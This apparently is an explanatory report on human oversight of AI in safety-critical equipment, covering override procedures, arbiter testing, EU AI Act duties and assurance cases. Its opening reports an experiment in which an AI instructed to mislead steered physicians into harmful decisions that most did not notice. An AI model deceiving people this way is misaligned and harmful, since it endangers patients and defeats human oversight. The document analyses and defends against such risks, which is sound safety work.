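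Harmful decisions rose from 2 to 49 per cent when the AI was instructed to mislead, and correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 per cent. The misleading AI led 190 physicians to make at least one harmful decision. Of these, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic manipulation, and more experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

The experiment measures what could happen if an attacker altered a model's instructions, or if a model pursued some aim of its own. It is strong evidence about those cases because the participants were specialists making decisions in their own field. It doesn't show that doctors who use AI make harmful decisions half the time, since no hospital instructs its AI to harm patients. The model in the other condition wasn't an ordinary one either, because it had been told which way to steer the participants. The experiment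 also shows that having the final say doesn't protect anyone when the person deciding gets their understanding of the case from the AI.

A July 2026 OECD entry, *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, supports the same conclusion. It describes a study in Spain in which more than 200 physicians often trusted incorrect AI recommendations even when data on patients' recovery contradicted them. The summary is AI-generated and gives no rates, so it is weak evidence.

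People seem less likely to catch bad advice when it looks plausible. An operator would probably accept the tank AI's advice, since "keep filling, the level is steady at 6 metres" looks normal. An approval step should therefore show the verified readings first, ask the operator for a decision, and only then reveal the recommendation. The three studies differ in many ways besides this order, and none tests it directly against the usual one, but the change would take little effort. Operators who have doubts also need somebody to ask. In the simulated ward, requests for a second opinion rose from 40 per cent before the AI's advice to 57 per cent after unsafe advice. The second person should also see the readings before the AI's advice, or the same argument may persuade both.

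### What the law says about overriding

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard, override or reverse their output. These people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state. An off switch is therefore not always enough, since switching off a ventilator, for example, can endanger the patient. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

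High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as many medical devices. The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The consolidated text of the Act gives the current dates.

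The power to override an AI doesn't include a power to override a safety limit, such as the tank's level stop.

A legal right to override is less useful if using it is risky. On 23 November 2026, Axios reported research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may face a greater malpractice risk. This could have a large effect on their decisions. Suppose that following dangerous advice does four units of harm and needlessly rejecting safe advice does one. By the earlier formula, the doctor should reject the advice when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a needless rejection also exposes the doctor to a lawsuit worth three units, the doctor's own threshold rises to 4/(4 + 4), or 50 per cent. The doctor would then be better off following advice that has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous.

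Making doctors equally liable for following bad advice wouldn't fully correct this. Adding three units on both sides gives a threshold of 4/(4 + 7), or about 36 per cent, which is still well above 20 per cent. Aviation handles this better because SERA.11014 states what the pilot must do and when the controller's responsibility ends. Hospitals and plants can't change the law of negligence, but they can write down when staff should reject AI advice. Someone who followed that procedure then has a record of the evidence, which is a better defence than remembering that they felt uneasy.

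### A procedure for overrides

Overfilling the tank does more harm than stopping early, so the procedure should make it easy for people to stop filling against the AI's recommendation and hard for them to continue against it.

| Override | Who may act | Evidence needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop filling | Anyone on site | Any concern, even a smell | Until the conditions for a restart are met |
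| Cancel the AI's lower stopping level | The operator | A verified level less than a minute old, and a check of the AI's stated reason | Two hours |
| Replace the level sensors | The operator, with a worker at the sight glass | A report from the glass every minute | Until a report is more than a minute late |
| Bypass the arbiter for maintenance | The supervisor and a technician together | The inlet closed and locked, and seen to be so | Until the work ends or the shift does, whichever is sooner |
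| Fill past 9.3 metres | Nobody | None is sufficient | Only a design review can change the limit |

The AI may prompt any of the first three by raising a concern, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Equipment needs a different override table when neither acting nor holding back is reliably safe. Withholding a drug may harm a patient as much as giving it, so a hospital should require equally good evidence for either choice and name a senior clinician who can answer within the time available. The procedure should also state which treatment continues if nobody can answer in time.

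The handover can follow SERA.11014. Whoever overrides announces it, and from then on others may pass on information but not contrary commands. Control returns when that person reports the end of the override and the control room acknowledges it. Anyone may still stop filling. Because the controller at Überlingen did not hear the Boeing crew's report, the arbiter should also display the override on every screen automatically. BFU recommended a similar measure for aircraft, in which advisories are sent directly to controllers.

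For each override, the software should record the time, the people involved, the command they replaced, the AI's version and recommendation, and the readings with how old each one was. The person who overrides adds a sentence explaining why, and someone later adds what turned out to be true. If people have to fill in a long form, they will override less often or make up the answers.

The same record should include approvals and how long each one took. An operator who has accepted 200 recommendations in a row, at four seconds each, has not been checking them. The plant should either give that operator fewer recommendations to approve or stop describing these acceptances as approvals.

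## Testing the rule and revising the ranking

The record of overrides and approvals shows what people did at the tank. To find out whether the rule works, the plant also has to count the times the arbiter acted and the times it should have acted but didn't.

### Four outcomes to count

Besides false interventions, the plant should count justified interventions, which stop commands that would have caused harm, and missed dangers, which are harmful commands that the arbiter lets through. It should also count interventions that caused harm, such as closing an inlet so fast that the supply pipe burst. The tank level may have justified such an intervention, so it can appear in two counts.

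The arbiter's log records only its interventions. If the arbiter misses a danger, the log has no entry, and nobody has a reason to look for the miss unless the tank overflows. Harm caused by an intervention is usually recorded elsewhere. The level log shows a clean stop at 9.3 metres, but the pipe that the stop cracked appears two days later on the maintenance department's repair list.

Reviewers can start looking for missed dangers by checking when the float switch tripped, because a trip means the rule's own stops have failed. Reviewing a random sample of accepted commands is much less useful. If one command in 100,000 is a missed danger, a sample of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Reviewers should concentrate on commands given when the tank was nearly full.

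An independent check can also show how many dangers the arbiter misses. Suppose engineers review a month of readings without seeing the arbiter's decisions and find 50 dangerous commands, 45 of which the arbiter had stopped. The arbiter's catch rate is then about 90 per cent. If the engineers and the arbiter tend to overlook the same kind of danger, the true rate is lower.

To find harm from interventions, someone has to follow up each stop for a day or so and check everything connected to the tank. The first large field test of TCAS, the airliner collision avoidance system, revealed side effects. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Interim Reports Give TCAS Mixed Reviews* (1992), the problems included excessive changes of altitude and advisories to aircraft that were already properly separated. If a log had recorded only whether two aircraft missed each other, an excessive climb would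 have looked like a success even if it took the aircraft towards a third.

### Why most interventions can be false

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsafe. The arbiter catches 99 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the safe ones. It makes 99 justified interventions and 999 false ones (1 per cent of 99,900), so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 interventions are justified.

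The arbiter is still worth having at the tank. If an overflow is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the justified interventions prevent 9,900 units of harm and the false ones cause 999. But operators see ten needless stops for each useful one, and they don't see the overflows the arbiter prevented. Eventually someone will bypass it to get through a busy shift. If operators bypass it a third of the time, it catches only 66 per cent of the unsafe commands, so an arbiter that catches 95 per cent and stays connected would be safer.

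The table shows how several changes would affect these numbers.

| Change | Justified | False | Share justified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
| Catch every unsafe command | 100 | 999 | 9% | 0 |
| Wrongly reject only 0.1% of safe commands | 99 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Stop only if two independent checks agree | 98 | 10 | 91% | 2 |
| Check only the 10,000 commands given near the limit | 99 | 99 | 50% | 1 |
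| Use a better AI, with 10 unsafe commands | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 |

Catching the last unsafe command barely raises the operator's confidence, whereas rejecting fewer safe commands raises it a lot. Requiring two checks to agree removes nearly all the false interventions but doubles the missed dangers, and it helps much less if the checks make the same mistakes. Checking only near the limit works if all the dangerous commands occur there. The plant can also make each false intervention less disruptive, for instance by holding a doubtful command for a minute while the operator looks at the readings, as long as the level is well below 9.3 metres.

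When the AI improves, the arbiter looks worse because it has fewer unsafe commands to catch but nearly as many safe ones to reject. Staff may conclude that the arbiter has deteriorated even though it has not changed.

How people experience an intervention also affects whether they trust the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied test pilots who used Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground. The pilots' trust depended on the system intervening only when needed, on its manoeuvres being like those they would have chosen, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. A plant can provide similar training by letting operators watch the arbiter stop a test fill before they have to rely on it.

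### Ground collision avoidance in small aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored evaluations of ground collision avoidance for small private aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA software adapted to the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. The software continuously predicts three escape paths: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It intervenes only when the last usable path is about to come within 50 feet of the terrain, which leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible.

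To measure protection, the researchers simulated 64,493 flights over southern California, with random positions, speeds, bank angles and winds. One autopilot flew the aircraft, often towards the ground, and a second took over when the software triggered a recovery. The software intervened in 49,804 flights, and the aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of them, which gives a protection rate of 98.45 per cent. The crashes were concentrated in the mountains, and many happened at low speed, when the aircraft has little ability to climb.

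The protection rate has two weaknesses. The researchers report no missed dangers, but they excluded the only one because the simulation had started that aircraft very close to the terrain. Every simulated flight also carried a single pilot and partly filled tanks, although the team's earlier tests had found that the software predicted a heavy aircraft's path less accurately. The rate therefore applies to a lightly loaded Cessna and might be lower for a full one.

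To test for false interventions, Hook and colleagues replayed the position reports that real Cessnas had broadcast near Los Angeles in early 2021. The reports covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The software would have intervened 6,757 times, or twice an hour, and at least once in 34 per cent of the segments. None of the flights had hit the ground, so nearly all of these interventions would have been unnecessary, except for some during practice emergency landings.

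Most of these interventions were near runways, many while pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. The software already ignored threats above mapped runways, which cut the interventions in the March data from 3,482 to 1,819. Some of the remaining interventions came from bad data, such as a reported position beside the runway when the aircraft was on it, or an altitude that dropped almost to zero within seconds. The broadcasts also left out the bank angle, which the researchers had to estimate, so a system with its own sensors might intervene more or less often.

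LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, flew a version of the NASA software in a real aircraft and reported a more favourable result, with few needless interventions in 53 flights. But those flights totalled only 61 hours, and the replay covered 55 times as many hours of ordinary flying. The replay is therefore better evidence of how often the software would interrupt private pilots. The flight test does show that the software can work with a commercially available autopilot.

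LeClair and colleagues propose a target of no more than one needless intervention per 1,000 hours in cruise, and one per ten hours during continuous low flight in mountains. The replay's rate of two an hour isn't directly comparable, because the replay included so many landings. The flight test was far too short to show whether the software meets the cruise target.

They also distinguish crashes that the system fails to prevent from crashes that it causes. They would accept at most one failure to clear the terrain per 1,000 flight hours, but only one intervention that creates a risk of collision per 10,000 hours near airports and per 100,000 hours en route. The limits on interventions are stricter because a needless manoeuvre can kill somebody who was flying safely, while a pilot whose rescue fails was already about to hit a hill.

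The overall measure borrowed from TCAS is the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. If there would have been 100 collisions without the system, and it prevents 80 of them but causes five others, the ratio is (20 + 5)/100 = 0.25. The ratio would be the same if the system prevented 75 collisions and caused none. Regulators therefore need the number of collisions the system causes as well as the ratio.

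Neither measurement by Hook and colleagues counts crashes that the system causes. The simulations put aircraft in danger to test whether the software could save them, and the replay recorded when the software would have intervened but did not simulate what would have happened next. The researchers warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft. Somebody should simulate those manoeuvres before anyone installs the system.

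They conclude that the software favors strong protection but causes many false interventions, and suggest giving up some protection to reduce them. Most of the simulated recoveries cleared the terrain by more than the 50-foot buffer, so the software could act slightly later, using some of the extra clearance. Enlarging the area around runways where the software ignores threats would also help, but a pilot who descends too early on the way to a runway would then lose protection.

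### Building the test cases

Engineers have to create faults to test the arbiter, because a plant can't wait for real ones. They should do this first in a simulator and then at the tank, with water instead of the usual liquid. They should write down the expected result of each test beforehand, so that nobody can reinterpret a bad result as a good one.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
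|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensors | Holds both readings at 8.7 metres while the pump runs | An alarm sounds, the tank counts as full and filling stops |
| Repeated spikes | Adds a false value for half a second, many times | The software rejects that sensor and tells the operator |
| Stale record | Closes the outlet but leaves the log showing it open | Filling stops at 9.3 metres, whatever the AI recommends |
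| Conflicting limits | Sets the level at 9.3 metres, with the supply pipe near its limit and the second tank full | The pump slows to a halt over two minutes, then the inlet closes |
| Lost communication | Cuts the link between the sensors and the arbiter | The readings expire within a minute and filling stops |
| Many units at once | Brings 50 tanks to 9.3 metres at the same instant | The supply pipe stays below its pressure limit |

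The test with 50 tanks may well reveal a fault in the rule. Under the rule, each tank closes gently if another on the line is already closing. If all 50 check at the same instant, each may detect no other tank closing and use the 30-second closure, and the combined surge could burst the pipe. A single controller for the whole supply line would solve this.

Testers also need a way to think of cases that nobody has experienced. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an established method for considering what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. For AI, they suggest adding questions such as what would happen if the output were a lie. Testers can also draw cases from past accidents, as the team that flew the NASA software did when it recreated real crashes to see whether the software would have avoided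 them.

Deliberate tests can suggest why a rule fails, and random tests can then show how much that cause matters. Before the large simulation, Hook and colleagues changed one factor at a time, such as wind or weight, and compared the predicted path with the simulated one. In left turns with a 30-knot wind, the difference exceeded the allowed tolerance by up to 200 feet. The random flights later showed that left-turn recoveries also had the lowest protection rate, 96.61 per cent against 98.78 for right turns, which the earlier prediction errors may explain.

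The right result depends on the equipment. LeClair and colleagues want a collision avoidance system to go into standby when its position, altitude or speed data become too inaccurate, whereas the tank's arbiter has to stop the pump. Testers should also combine faults, because a lost link during a conflict between limits is a more realistic emergency than either alone. The six tests above make 15 pairs.

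### How many trials a higher rank takes

Suppose the AI has passed every test so far, and the plant wants to know whether to trust it more. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row would be less than 5 per cent.

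Two hundred fills without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. In the earlier comparison with two agreeing sensors, the AI needed an error rate below 1 in 90,000 in cases where somebody had closed a valve without recording it. Showing that takes 270,000 trials without a failure. If such a case came up once a month, the plant would need 22,500 years, so nearly all the trials would have to be simulations.

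Testing alone is impractical for the rarest failures. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take about 115,000 years to show that airliners meet the required rate for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion hours. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Repeating one fill 30,000 times in a simulator is closer to one trial than to 30,000. Testers have to choose cases at random from the conditions the plant will meet, including the difficult ones, and they need a reliable way to check each answer. If foam never covers the sensors in the simulation, the result doesn't apply to a tank where it does.

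A model update can invalidate all the earlier trials, because they tested a different model. If the supplier updates the AI every month, the plant would have to run about 1,000 trials a day to reach 30,000 before the next version arrives. Changes at the plant have a similar effect. A new pump that fills the tank twice as fast, or a new liquid that foams, creates conditions the old trials did not cover.

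Aircraft makers examine how each system works as well as testing it, so they have reason to believe that it has few or no faults before testing starts. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another *n* without one. If they were already 95 per cent confident that the design had no faults, then after the same test it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without a failure. A maker can then begin with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify the next.

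Bloomfield and Rushby think that an AI can't get this discount at present, because nobody understands a trained network's inner workings well enough to have that prior confidence. They also cite an objection by Koopman, the vehicle-safety researcher, that extending trust year by year on tests and experience alone makes early users bear more of the risk. A plant can build up a record at little risk by having the AI make its decisions in parallel while the existing rule stays in control, although this can't show how the equipment would have responded to the AI's commands.

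### What a case for high trust contains

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA report from July 2026 (Paul, Prince and colleagues), shows that a case for high trust needs much more than a good test score. It considers a hypothetical AI that keeps an aircraft on the centre of the runway after touchdown. "DAL A" is the strictest of aviation's design assurance levels, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

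Each of three cameras feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the network's training images. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The argument for trusting a network has three parts, and engineers have to support each with evidence:

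- **Intent:** the written requirements fully and correctly describe what people want the network to do, and the training data suit the conditions in which it will operate.
- **Correctness:** the finished network meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing in the network beyond what the requirements call for can have an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers usually can't trace a requirement to a particular part of a neural network. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an accident, and to guard against each one either inside the component or in the equipment that receives its output. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

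Paul and colleagues' hazard assessment begins with the aircraft and works down to the network. Losing the steering estimate and receiving a misleading one could both be catastrophic. The network may also give a wrong answer for a normal image it wasn't trained on. They classify this as a failure condition because it could steer an aircraft off the runway, though developers might regard it as ordinary inaccuracy. The network can't detect such errors itself, so they rely on comparing the results from the three cameras. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

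This requirement doesn't cover cases where darkness or wet tarmac misleads two networks in the same way, because they will agree and no announcement will follow. An announcement also doesn't steer the aircraft, which matters most in the version without a human supervisor. A complete design would need a rule for what takes control next.

Paul and colleagues also require the people who develop the network and the people who judge it to use separate data sets and not to share them. Otherwise developers could tune the network to pass the final test.

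The example network shows why an overall score is not enough. When researchers trained a version only on afternoon images, its error was about 21 times as large at night as in the afternoon. A version trained on all conditions did much better, but its night-time error, measured as an average squared difference, was still 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. The average across all four is about 6.4, which hides how badly the network does at night. The test set contained 26,396 images, but they all came from one simulated runway and a camera that took a picture every second. Many must be nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

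The report is a plan for an argument and does not show that any network warrants this level of trust. Paul and colleagues leave open how to estimate a network's probability of failure, check whether the data represent real conditions, and detect failures during operation. Without an estimate of that probability, nobody can say whether to rank the network above or below another source of evidence.

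### Whether to promote an AI

The best argument for promotion is the low base rate of unsafe recommendations. If 10 in 100,000 are unsafe, the arbiter makes about 100 false interventions for each justified one, and if only one in 100,000 is unsafe, it makes about 1,000. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false intervention, the arbiter does roughly as much good as harm in the first case. In the second, it does ten times as much harm as good, so a hospital that kept overruling such an AI out of caution would be injuring patients.

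This argument is much weaker for the tank, where a needless stop does little harm and the AI can already lower the stopping level. It is stronger for equipment such as a ventilator, where extra caution can also hurt the patient.

One argument against ranking an AI's recommendation higher is that its average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose one model errs once in 1,000 cases and each error does one unit of harm. Another errs once in 10,000 cases, but each error does 100 units. Over the same number of cases, the second model does ten times as much harm even though it errs a tenth as often.

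Bloomfield and Rushby favour putting guards on AI, preferably ones simple enough for engineers to understand fully. But they accept that this isn't always possible. A guard for a driverless car has to recognise other vehicles, which takes machine learning, so some trust in AI is unavoidable. They suggest layers, in which simpler guards check the more complex ones. The tank's guard doesn't need AI, because a float switch can detect a high level.

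The disagreement is easier to settle one decision at a time. The tank's AI may not now restart the pump after a stop. The plant could let it do so once the verified level has been low enough for ten minutes, with the 9.3-metre stop still in force. If the AI restarts the pump at the wrong moment, the arbiter stops the pump again. This would give the AI more authority and limit the damage if allowing restarts is a mistake. Permission to fill past 9.3 metres would still need a design review.

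Before granting the new permission, the plant should freeze the AI's version and have people who did not develop it choose the trials. They should report results separately for each important condition, such as a closed outlet or a failed sensor, and base the decision on the worst result. They should also count the harm from false interventions under the existing rule, because the plant needs that number to tell what it would gain by granting the permission.

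The permission should lapse whenever the model or the plant changes in a way the trials did not cover. The plant should also decide in advance what would end it sooner. Suppose the trials suggested that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the AI's restarts are dangerous. If that were true, the chance of two or more dangerous restarts in the first 1,000 would be less than 1 in 200. Two would therefore be enough to return the decision to the operator while engineers find out what the trials missed.
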